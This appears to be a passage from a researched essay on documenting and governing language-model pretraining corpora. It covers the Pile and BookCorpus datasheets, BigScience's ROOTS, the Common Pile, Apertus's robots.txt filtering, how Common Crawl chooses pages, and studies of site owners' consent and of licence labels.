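EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, released the Pile on 1 January 2021. The pretraining corpus contains 825 gibibytes of text in 211 million documents from 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, program code, patents and film subtitles. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao published the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) a year later. Developers had already trained several language models on the corpus by then, so the datasheet's questions could no longer influence how the data was collected.

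Many of the answers go through the Pile's 22 sources one by one. They are informative where a source has a single, orderly origin. For instance, the Pile contains every article in the medical archive PubMed Central as of June 2020. Biderman and colleagues can say much less about the web pages. They arbitrarily chose "a tiny fraction" of Common Crawl, filtered it heavily, and do not know the date of its oldest page.

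They also don't know how others collected the subtitles or the court opinions, how old the subtitles and the self-published books are, what the collectors of existing datasets earned, or how representative any of the sources is. They explain that the corpus is too large for anyone to check systematically that every text is what it seems to be.

The answers about people are short. Nobody notified the people whose writing is in the Pile, offered them a way to withdraw consent, or assessed how the corpus might affect them. Whether they had consented varies by source. Biderman and colleagues write that they do not know how much sensitive information, such as religion or health, the corpus contains, but they expect to find some. They answer "Not applicable" when asked whether a reader could identify individuals. That answer is hard to defend because the corpus includes 517,401 emails from employees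 of Enron, the collapsed energy company.

Other gaps were unrelated to size. The datasheet never replaces the placeholder "[date]" with the collection dates for two sources. It also says that all data collection ended on 1 September 2020, but describes posts from the discussion site Hacker News that run to about 20 September. A diary kept during the work would probably have prevented both errors.

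Still, the datasheet contains useful admissions. Biderman and colleagues state that Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, consists almost entirely of copyrighted works and comes from a copy of a private file-sharing site. They argue that American law permits this use. Whether or not they are right, an author who disagrees has a specific claim to dispute.

### BookCorpus

BookCorpus is an older and much smaller pretraining corpus, with about 985 million words of fiction from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT built it to match scenes in films with passages in books. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for its early GPT models. The researchers who built it described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics.

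In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) documented BookCorpus, a dataset neither had helped to build. "Documentation debt" is the backlog that builds up when people use a dataset widely but document it sparsely. The dataset's builders no longer offered it for download, but Bandy and Vincent found the files through a security hole in the builders' website. They reported the hole. They worked through every datasheet question and added a few of their own, such as why the authors had written the books.

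The builders had reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent looked for repeated file names, compared the files, and found only 7,185 unique books. Six of the books appeared five times each. Another 98 files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the builders' minimum of 20,000 words. Anyone with the files could have discovered this with standard software, but papers kept repeating the figure of 11,038.

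Bandy and Vincent also found many copyright notices in BookCorpus. A sentence telling readers who did not buy the book to return to Smashwords and buy a copy occurs 788 times. Another forbidding redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes, occurs 111 times. They conclude that distributing BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions on many books, though they leave the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts. They matched 2,680 books to current Smashwords listings, and 406 of those were no longer free.

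Romance novels made up 26 percent of BookCorpus, compared with 16 percent of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. Part of the difference may come from duplicates, which only the BookCorpus figure includes. Some of the novels are explicit, and Bandy and Vincent worry that a model trained on them could produce similar text for readers who did not ask for it.

Outsiders make mistakes as well. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but they swapped two digits in the calculation; the correct result is about 3,210. They also cannot be sure that the files they examined are the version Google used to train BERT.

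| Question | The Pile, answered by its builders | BookCorpus, answered by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| When did the builders collect the data? | June to September 2020 | Unknown |
| How did they pay the collectors? | With authorship of a paper; unknown for existing datasets | Unknown |
| Did they keep the raw data? | Yes | Unknown |
| Did anyone review the ethics? | Not formally | Probably not |
| Did the writers consent? | Varies by source | No |
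| How does the sample compare with the whole? | Unknown | About 2 percent of Smashwords, with too much romance |
| Are there errors or duplicates? | Probably some noise; two web sources deduplicated | Thousands of duplicates, 98 empty files |

A good account of a pretraining corpus needs knowledge of both its history and its contents, and a single author filling in a form seldom has both. The builders of the Pile could explain what they had done, but they had not examined the contents closely. When outsiders documented BookCorpus, they had to guess at much of its history, though they knew what it contained.

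The datasheet for the Pile also omits findings from the datasheet for BookCorpus. The Pile includes BookCorpus2, a newer collection from Smashwords. Biderman and colleagues cite Bandy and Vincent's study but do not mention BookCorpus2 when they list the sources that contain copyrighted works.

### Whether the forms help, and who fills them in

Karen Boyd tested how datasheets affect their readers in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 engineers a machine-learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also got a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. The evidence is encouraging, but the study was small and the engineers knew that someone was listening. In ordinary work,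 an engineer with a deadline may not open the datasheet at all.

The benefit to builders is more doubtful. Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions about their own datasets. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI and often struggled to imagine what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and be automatic wherever possible. If these 14 are typical, simply answering the questions does not produce the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped for.

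How fully dataset builders complete these forms varies widely. Xinyu Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the documentation pages for datasets on Hugging Face. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9 percent for datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, had the least text. Good cards may attract users, but it seems at least as likely that builders put more work into documenting datasets they know are popular.

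Expectations in a field seem to matter too. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers in scientific data journals.

| Topic | NeurIPS papers that cover it | Data-journal papers that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalising from the data | 65% | 8% |
| Social concerns | 58% | 12% |
| Maintenance policy | 54% | 0.4% |
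| Speech context (language datasets only) | 72% | 17% |

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the conference's expectations from other differences between the fields. Even at NeurIPS, nearly half the papers had no maintenance policy.

A dataset's form can also be of little use. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 6 of the 25 NeurIPS datasets they examined had no datasheet or similar document. Among the rest, some builders had altered the standard form in ways that dropped essential details, while others gave vague or unverifiable answers.

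Judging the answers is difficult. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each dataset's documentation on 19 points, such as ethics and representativeness. In one case, three raters scored how well the documentation addressed keeping the data reliable when others reuse it. One gave full marks because the dataset had a maintenance plan and a permanent identifier, another gave partial marks, and the third gave none because the plan did not address reliability at all. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement improved over several rounds, but the raters gained practice while the team improved the instructions, so it is unclear which helped.

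Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that conferences need measurable standards for the data, in addition to documentation. They propose criteria for ten aspects of quality, including originality, reproducibility and quality checks, and try them by hand on 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track. Their point is fair, since a builder can describe a bad dataset thoroughly and honestly.

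### Automatic filling

Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, and users added over 32,000 a month in 2025. That is too many for people to write a careful datasheet for each one. Even at NeurIPS, where authors have a strong reason to comply, 16 percent of respondents to a 2025 survey had trouble submitting, mainly because of hosting rules and the Croissant metadata.

Arda and colleagues examined how much of this work a language model could do. They collected 602 papers about datasets and checked which of the 30 Croissant fields each paper covered. The average was 19.2 fields, or 64 percent. People checked the answers for 102 of the papers. All 102 described what the data was for, and 95 percent described limitations, but only 51 percent had a maintenance plan, 30 percent covered sensitive personal information, 26 percent gave the collection period, and 24 percent stated a licence.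 The count covers only the papers, so some of the missing licences are probably on the datasets' own pages.

The overall average is less certain than it looks, because a model labelled the other 500 papers without human review. The field on whether a dataset still receives updates was filled in for all of the checked papers but only 8 percent of the unchecked ones. The papers are unlikely to differ that much. More likely, the reviewers and the model filled in the field differently when a paper did not mention updates.

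Arda and colleagues then tested 24 automatic systems on 88 of the checked papers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.709 out of 1, when it read the whole paper and filled in every field in a single pass. Systems that split the work into steps did worse. With the same model, they left 11 to 15 percent of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4 percent for the single pass. Models released since then would probably score higher.

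Of the faults human checkers found in model-written drafts, 43 percent were incomplete answers, 20 percent were information from the wrong part of the paper, and less than 10 percent were made-up information. A builder who knows the dataset could correct most of these faults in a few minutes.

Gebru and colleagues object to automation for a different reason. They write that creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated", because automation would let builders avoid thinking about the questions. Better models do not resolve this objection, since even a perfect automatic datasheet would inform users without making builders any more thoughtful.

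The obvious compromise is to have people check a model's draft, but the benchmark suggests that a builder who receives a plausible paragraph about bias will often approve it without asking what is missing. The benchmark's checked answers began as drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at least three people rated and corrected. For ten of the papers, Arda and colleagues repeated the process with drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score on these papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Since the papers were the same, the checkers must have kept much of whichever draft they were given. They were not necessarily careless, because two different descriptions of a cleaning process can both be acceptable.

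Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, prefers interactive tools, which guide a person through the questions, over full automation, but accepts that a weak automatically generated document is better than none. That is reasonable for the many datasets whose builders would otherwise write nothing, although the gain there may be small, since Arda and colleagues found that the scores fell steadily from the best-documented papers to the sparsest.

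For a pretraining corpus, it makes sense to divide the form's questions between software and the corpus's builders. Software can count documents, list websites, record crawl dates and report how many pages each filter removed, more reliably than a person writing from memory. It could have filled in both dates missing from the Pile's datasheet. The builders should answer the questions about purpose, consent, possible harm and the reasons for each choice, preferably starting from a blank page. Answering "Not applicable" to the datasheet's question about identifying individuals was a judgement that required someone at EleutherAI to consider the Enron emails first.

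## Stating what a web corpus is for before collecting it

In the lifecycle framework, the requirements specification starts with the intended uses of the data. A firm that wants to sort customer complaints can list its intended uses on one page, but the builders of a general-purpose language model can't, because other people will use the model to write code, translate letters, summarise court rulings and do things nobody has thought of yet.

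In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) explain that earlier language datasets mostly served one purpose each. Developers of a large language model expect what it learns from its corpus to apply to far more tasks, subjects and settings within the same language. A sceptic could conclude that a specification for such a corpus would be empty, because if the intended use is "anything", then any text might help, more text is always better, and no corpus could fail to meet the specification.

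But builders can foresee the likely uses without listing all of them. The builders of a chatbot, for example, can expect people to ask it about their symptoms. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the race to build larger language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that having many applications does not excuse developers from thinking about the people a model could affect.

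Many requirements for a corpus do not depend on how it will be used. Builders can require that every text be in a language they can read, come from a source that someone has described, carry a licence that permits copying, or come from a website whose owner hasn't objected. A corpus can fail any of these requirements, but they mostly help builders decide which text to leave out, not how much Swahili is enough or whether it matters that the corpus has no recipes. Three large projects have tried such requirements.

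### ROOTS: chosen languages and described sources

BigScience was a year-long research collaboration that began in May 2021 around the company Hugging Face and a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its more than 1,000 participants built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus, and used it to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) give the goal as an openly available multilingual model about as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but trained on better documented and more representative data. ROOTS therefore had a stated use in research on large language models.

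According to *BLOOM* (2022), the participants first chose eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then expanded from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its processing. This commitment was meant to avoid the errors common in corpora that use only software to identify languages. The rule also made the list depend on who volunteered. The 46 natural languages in ROOTS include Basque and Catalan but not German, Japanese or Russian.

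Participants also described possible sources in a shared catalogue, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They identified 252 sources, at least 21 for each language category, and proposed another 456 websites to widen the geographical coverage. They looked up these sites' pages in Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling the sites themselves, a method they call pseudo-crawling. This let them choose which sites their web text came from.

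People had already chosen the content, so the team used automatic filters only to remove text that was not "written by humans for humans", such as spam. *BLOOM* treats human selection of sources as the more accountable way to decide what belongs in a corpus.

The chosen sources left BigScience about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time, so it added OSCAR, a processed version of Common Crawl's February 2021 release. Laurençon and colleagues also say that leaving out Common Crawl might have spoiled comparisons with earlier models, which had relied heavily on it. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers had set the filter thresholds, but OSCAR still makes up 38 percent of ROOTS, and no participant picked the websites in it.

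The corpus is also less representative than its list of languages suggests. English makes up 30 percent of the text, while the 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa together make up less than 0.03 percent, or about 0.4 gigabytes. Swahili, the largest of them, has 0.24 gigabytes, compared with 485 for English. Each language category has at least 21 sources, but this did not prevent the imbalance because sources differ greatly in size. A target for the amount of text in each language would at least have made the shortfall explicit.

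Because of a processing bug, the program code in ROOTS includes only files under the GPL, a family of free-software licences. Laurençon and colleagues disclose the bug, so outsiders know the restriction was accidental.

The cost to BLOOM's performance is unknown, because there is no twin of BLOOM trained on an ordinary web crawl to compare it with.

### The governance plan for ROOTS

Jernite and colleagues, a separate BigScience group, designed a structure for controlling the data. They based it on eight values, including consent, privacy and a fair share of the rewards, and divided the work among six roles. One organisation may hold several roles.

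| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share their text |
| Providers | Make text available to others |
| Hosts | Gather and store text, and serve it under agreed conditions |
| Modelers | State what data they need, and use it within the conditions |
| Stewardship organisation | Bring the parties together and supply standard agreements |
| Helpers (lawyers and advocacy groups) | Check that decisions respect people's rights and local law |

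Suppose a newspaper provides its archive for research only. It signs an agreement with a host, and the host must pass the restriction on to every modeler, a principle called contractual flow-down. If someone named in an article makes a valid request to remove it, the host deletes the article. Modelers may not pass on copies, and their agreement may oblige them to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time, so that the article eventually disappears from their computers too. Jernite and colleagues want hosts around the world, partly so that people who object can deal with a host under their own legal system.

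This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a datasheet does, because an outsider can make a demand and the host has to respond.

BigScience did not manage to set up the full international organisation before training began. Jernite and colleagues found legal agreements among the most difficult hurdles, since they must satisfy the laws of every party's region. The timetable was another problem. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write in *BigScience* that a project should understand its governance before it looks for sources, and find the sources before it prepares the data. But the supercomputer was available only for a limited period, so BigScience had to do much of this work in parallel, with mixed success.

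Participants did carry out parts of the plan. They asked some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a collection of scientific papers. They kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so they could trace each text and treat it according to its own conditions. They opened direct access to 223 of the corpus's 498 components and held back the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with providers. Researchers can apply for access to the full corpus. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) presents a way for everyone else to examine the sources and comment on them without obtaining a copy.

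BigScience made its decisions by consensus, under an ethical charter that participants drafted together. Few of the people whose writing is in the corpus can have taken part. Laurençon and colleagues concede that getting consent from the people who wrote the crawled text was "next to impossible".

### The Common Pile: open licences only

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, ask whether anyone can train a good language model using only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. They take their definition of "open" from the Open Definition 2.1, an existing standard that requires the copyright holder to have given everyone permission to use, change and share the work for any purpose. It allows Creative Commons licences that require only credit, for instance, but excludes those that forbid commercial use or adaptations. An outside standard is a good choice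 for a requirement because builders who run short of text can't quietly loosen it.

The team applied the rule strictly, leaving out several collections whose licences it could not trust. It also avoided text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether an open licence is valid for the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

The team's software searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons marks to find openly licensed pages. Some marks applied only to a photograph on the page, so people checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept those where the licence covered everything. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and used software to transcribe 1.1 million videos.

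The finished corpus has about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, program code, court decisions and old books. It has little of the everyday writing that fills most web corpora, such as blog posts about bicycle repair, because people who write such things seldom attach a licence.

Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered and reweighted version of their own corpus, the Common Pile, beat models trained on three earlier open-licence corpora on every benchmark, and it beat a model trained on the Pile on all but two. FineWeb, a corpus of unlicensed web text, produced the best model on most benchmarks, although the Common Pile model did best on two that test academic knowledge.

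The Common Pile model did much worse on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues. Results on HellaSwag depend heavily on text about subjects such as hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of it. This gap resulted from a licensing requirement, not from a decision that the model should know less about these subjects.

An open licence is also not quite consent to training language models. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one did not necessarily have that use in mind.

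### Apertus: legal compliance

Apertus is a pair of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes data rules designed to comply with the EU AI Act and similar laws. Two of the project's advisers, from the law firm Vischer, assessed the use of training data under Swiss law.

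The Apertus team relied mostly on existing corpora such as FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, so it had to apply its requirements to text that others had already collected. The main requirement concerns robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit. Builders who respect these files usually do so only when they crawl. But an owner who allowed crawlers in 2016 may have blocked them since, after learning that companies train language models on web pages. The team therefore applied the owners' robots.txt rules as of January 2025 to all pages from 2013 to 2024.

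The team ranked websites by how much text each contributed and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They then downloaded the current robots.txt file from every site they could still reach. If a file blocked AI crawlers on their list, they removed the blocked content from all years. If they found no file, they kept the text. The filter removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

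Those are small losses for models trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, partly because the rule assumes permission unless a site opts out. The owner of a website that closed in 2020 has no way to opt out, and someone who posted on a forum cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file. Opt-outs on sites too small for the ranking also appear to have had no effect.

In The Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues treat a lack of explicit permission as refusal. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call their content "permissive" after removing the sites that opted out, but Kandpal and colleagues would reject most of it. They point out that FineWeb's open licence covers the collection and not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright.

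*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measures the "data compliance gap", the difference in a model's performance when its training data leaves out text that robots.txt files exclude. The gap was not significant, and the study recommends that developers respect the files. However, the experiments were limited to models that a university can afford to train, and the gap could grow with larger models or as more site owners opt out.

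The Apertus team applied the opt-out rule to every dataset but changed the mix of datasets during training, after testing candidate mixes on smaller models. The lifecycle framework similarly separates requirements from design. The team could keep looking for a better mix without reconsidering whose text it was allowed to use.

### Documentation debt and the need for scale

ROOTS, the Common Pile and Apertus all restrict the kind of text a builder may use. Bender and colleagues also want to limit the amount. They worry about documentation debt, in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, they argue, nobody can study the data well enough to reduce the harm it causes, and the people harmed have no recourse. They therefore recommend that builders budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget lets them document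 thoroughly.

If *B* hours are available for documentation and each unit of data takes *c* hours to document, the corpus can have at most *B*/*c* units. Depending on what counts as a unit, this rule can forbid pretraining corpora altogether or permit very large ones. Someone who spends five minutes on each web page can document about 24,000 pages in a working year, which is far too few for pretraining. If the unit is a source, one person who spends a month on each could document the 30 sources of the Common Pile in two and a half years.

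BookCorpus was small enough for two outsiders, Bandy and Vincent, to document years later, though they say only that they have begun to make up for its missing documentation. They expect some people to reply that larger datasets can dilute a corpus's worrying features. Bender and colleagues doubt this, because a large corpus can still come from a narrow group of people. For example, OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29.

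They also consider whether smaller models would hurt people who benefit from large ones, such as deaf people who use automatic captions. They answer that there may be other ways to improve captions, and that if large models turn out to be essential, developers can look for ways to limit the harm they do.

A harder objection is that models tend to improve with more data. The Common Pile offers a way to test how much performance a builder loses by using only known sources. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. They compared Comma with other developers' models, including Meta's first Llama, which had the same size and amount of training but used unlicensed text. Comma outperformed them on more than half of the benchmarks. It was particularly good at programming and again weak on HellaSwag.

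A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2. The team reached 2 trillion by going through the same mix of text about twice, so some sources appeared in training up to 16 times.

Alibaba's Qwen3 8B beat both versions on most benchmarks. The comparison is unfair because Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, but it shows how much text developers were using by 2025. The Comma mix for 1 trillion tokens already repeats some sources about six times. Training on 36 trillion tokens of the same mix would repeat those sources more than 200 times, and the model would probably learn little from most of the repeats.

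On this evidence, models trained only on described and openly licensed sources can match 2023 models with the same training budget, except in everyday knowledge. Those sources don't contain enough text to match the training budgets of later models. BigScience had the same problem in 2021, when it had described 252 sources but still needed the OSCAR web corpus.

It is also doubtful whether the Common Pile meets the standard that Bender and colleagues set. Its builders know where each source came from and on what terms, but they relied on classifiers to find toxic text because 8 terabytes is too much for people to read. A rule about licences also favours old text, since copyright expires. American books from before 1929 qualify automatically, regardless of how they portray women or colonial subjects. Bender and colleagues warn that language models can entrench older and less inclusive views,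 and a specification that mentioned only licences would allow a corpus full of such books.

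## Recording where web text came from and on what terms

A corpus builder who requires open licences or the owner's consent has to know where each text came from and on what terms it can be used. Web pages carry some of this information, but much of it is lost when their text is put into a corpus.

### One page from site to corpus

In an invented example, Halima, a gardener in Mombasa, posts an article in Swahili about tomato blight in March 2022. She wrote most of it herself, but she quotes two paragraphs from a textbook and uses another person's photograph. A reader, Otieno, asks a question below the article. The foot of the page links to a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse Halima's own text if they credit her.

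When Common Crawl's software fetches the page, it stores the address, the time and the server's response, which consists of a status code, HTTP headers and the page's code. The record has no field for the author, the licence or consent. Halima's name and the licence link are in the page's code, but other software would have to find them and work out which parts of the page they cover. The code doesn't show whether the textbook's publisher agreed to the quotation, or what Otieno would think of his question being used to train a language model.

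Text extraction drops the photograph and usually the foot of the page, including the licence link. It may also drop the indentation around the quotation, which makes the textbook's paragraphs look like Halima's. If the builder stores the page's URL with the text, anyone can check the original page, as long as it is still online and unchanged.

Suppose a farming portal copies the article in 2024 and leaves out Halima's name. If deduplication keeps the latest copy, as it did for Olmo 3, the address recorded in the corpus is real but leads to the wrong person. Another team may then merge the corpus with three others and keep only the text and the name of the collection. A builder may also have a language model rewrite the article as questions and answers, which leaves so few of Halima's sentences that a search for her wording finds nothing.

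### How Common Crawl chooses pages

No one at Common Crawl would have decided to include Halima's article. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reconstructs how the selection works from interviews with the organisation's director and main crawl engineer in 2023, and from its mailing list and other documents. For years Common Crawl relied mostly on lists of addresses that companies donated. Since 2017 it has ranked domains almost entirely by harmonic centrality, which measures how closely the rest of the web links to them. For a domain *x*, the usual formula is

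H(*x*) = Σ 1/d(*y*, *x*), summed over all other domains *y*,

where d(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain with no path to *x* adds nothing. If 40 domains link directly to Halima's site and another 200 reach it in two steps, its score is 40 + 200 × ½ = 140. A newspaper with 50,000 direct links scores at least 50,000. A link from the newspaper counts for no more than a link from a hobby site, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages.

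Common Crawl's software gives each page its domain's score, raises the score of new addresses and those it has not visited for a while, then fills a monthly quota. The database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. The director told Baack that Common Crawl limited each crawl to about three billion because one ten times larger would bring in "more junk". About half the addresses in each monthly crawl had been in an earlier one.

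This method favours well-connected sites. Baack argues that it makes pages from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. English also has an advantage, partly because multilingual sites tend to send their English version to Common Crawl's American servers. The staff acknowledge these limits. The engineer called the frequent claim that Common Crawl contains the entire web "absolutely not true", and the director described the dataset as an academic sample.

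Common Crawl's aims also differ from those of the people who now use it most. Gil Elbaz founded it after leaving Google, which he feared could become a "monopoly of innovation" because of the data it held. He wanted small companies and researchers to have similar raw material. Leaving the material uncurated serves that aim, since someone studying hate speech needs a crawl that contains it, though chatbot builders usually want it removed. Common Crawl leaves such decisions to its users, except when the crawler gets stuck in networks of spam pages and staff step in.

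Common Crawl can use a score and a quota to explain why a page is in a corpus, while a model builder can simply cite Common Crawl as the source. According to Baack, more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. Baack suggests that Common Crawl change its terms of use to require model builders to credit it or even disclose their filters, and wants a formal way for outsiders to request changes to the crawl. The study is a better guide to Common Crawl's intentions than to model builders' reasons, because Baack did not interview any model builders.

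### Refusals that come too late

Site owners can use the robots.txt file to refuse a crawler. To keep Common Crawl out, an owner would add the line `User-agent: CCBot`, which names the crawler, followed by `Disallow: /`, which covers the whole site. The convention dates from the 1990s and depends on the crawler's cooperation.

The robots.txt convention also lets a crawler that finds no file assume that there are no restrictions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a valid file on 96.4 percent of reputable news sites, but on only 493 of 672 working misinformation sites. Builders who follow the convention would treat the remaining 179 as open, whether or not their owners had considered crawlers.

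A crawler checks robots.txt when it visits. If Halima adds her two lines in September 2023, CCBot will stop crawling her site, but the copy from March 2022 will remain in the archive and in every corpus made from it. C4, a widely used corpus, comes from a crawl of April 2019, and OpenAI and Google did not introduce crawler names that let owners refuse AI training until 2023. The Apertus team voluntarily applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to older pages.

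Owners can also ask Common Crawl to remove old copies. The journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that these requests did not work as publishers might expect. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts his finding that the search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain articles from the site. Reisner also found wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains.

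In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), denied that the organisation had lied to publishers. He wrote that nobody can edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, Common Crawl leaves pages it has been asked to remove out of later crawls and hides them from its public indices. He added that the search tool was never meant to confirm removals.

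A stable archive is valuable for research, and other people already have copies of the old files. But Skrenta and Reisner agree that the pages are still in the archive. A publisher who used the search tool to check whether its pages had been removed would have wrongly concluded that they had.

In June 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the trade body Digital Content Next had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting members' protected content and remove what was already in the datasets. Common Crawl also publishes a registry of owners who have opted out, including the BBC, Reuters and *Le Monde*. A single entry from an American trade association covers more than 900 news sites. Model builders could at least apply these opt-outs to older crawls.

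### Changes in consent across 14,000 domains

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how many site owners had begun to refuse. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, took the 2,000 domains with the most text in each of three corpora drawn from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The lists overlap, so this gave 3,950 domains. The group added 10,000 domains chosen at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. It then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

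A token counted as restricted if its domain completely blocked a crawler from at least one of seven organisations. The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. For news sites in this group, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. A builder who respects these refusals would therefore lose little text overall but much of the text from the largest news sites.

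Website owners restricted some organisations' crawlers more than others. The table gives the share of text from C4's largest domains that each organisation's crawler could no longer collect.

| Crawler | Share of tokens blocked, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
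| Google Search | 1.0% |

Owners have to list each crawler by name, and many had presumably not heard of crawlers other than OpenAI's, so blocking OpenAI more often than Meta probably does not mean they preferred Meta. Some got the names wrong. 4.5 percent of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic says are not its crawlers, but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. The gap between OpenAI and Common Crawl matters most for provenance, because any developer, including OpenAI, can download Common Crawl's copy. At least an eighth of this text came from sites that blocked OpenAI but allowed Common Crawl.

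Terms of service were much more restrictive. The initiative estimates that 43 to 53 percent of the tokens came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use, although the margin of error for RefinedWeb is plus or minus 30 percentage points. Most crawlers ignore these restrictions because they are written in ordinary prose. The terms can also contradict the site's robots.txt file, as when an owner forbids AI training in the terms but doesn't restrict crawlers in the file. Owners who block all crawlers to deter companies may unintentionally block academics too.

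Longpre and colleagues do not say whether owners who had set no restrictions before 2023 consented to training. Some may have changed their minds, while others probably had only just learned that their pages were being used. Owners in the second group had no more consented to the use of their older pages than to the use of their newer ones.

They expected restrictions to rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points across the three corpora by April 2025. Later research also points to slower growth. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises a study of popular sites, which found that rules against AI crawlers surged and then increased more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites invited them. It also covers a study in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that some types of bot obeyed robots.txt more than others. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain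 to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Lisa Macpherson and Anna Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, accuse technology firms of sometimes ignoring owners' signals or masking where their crawlers come from. A refusal in robots.txt is therefore good evidence that the owner did not want the page crawled, but a crawler may have copied it anyway.

### Licences lost in repackaging

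The initiative's earlier audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), shows that terms go missing even when a dataset has named creators and a published paper. It traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that, for example, teaches a model to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by permitted use and compared the results with the labels on three sites that host or list datasets.

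| Site | No licence stated | Label agrees with the audit | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

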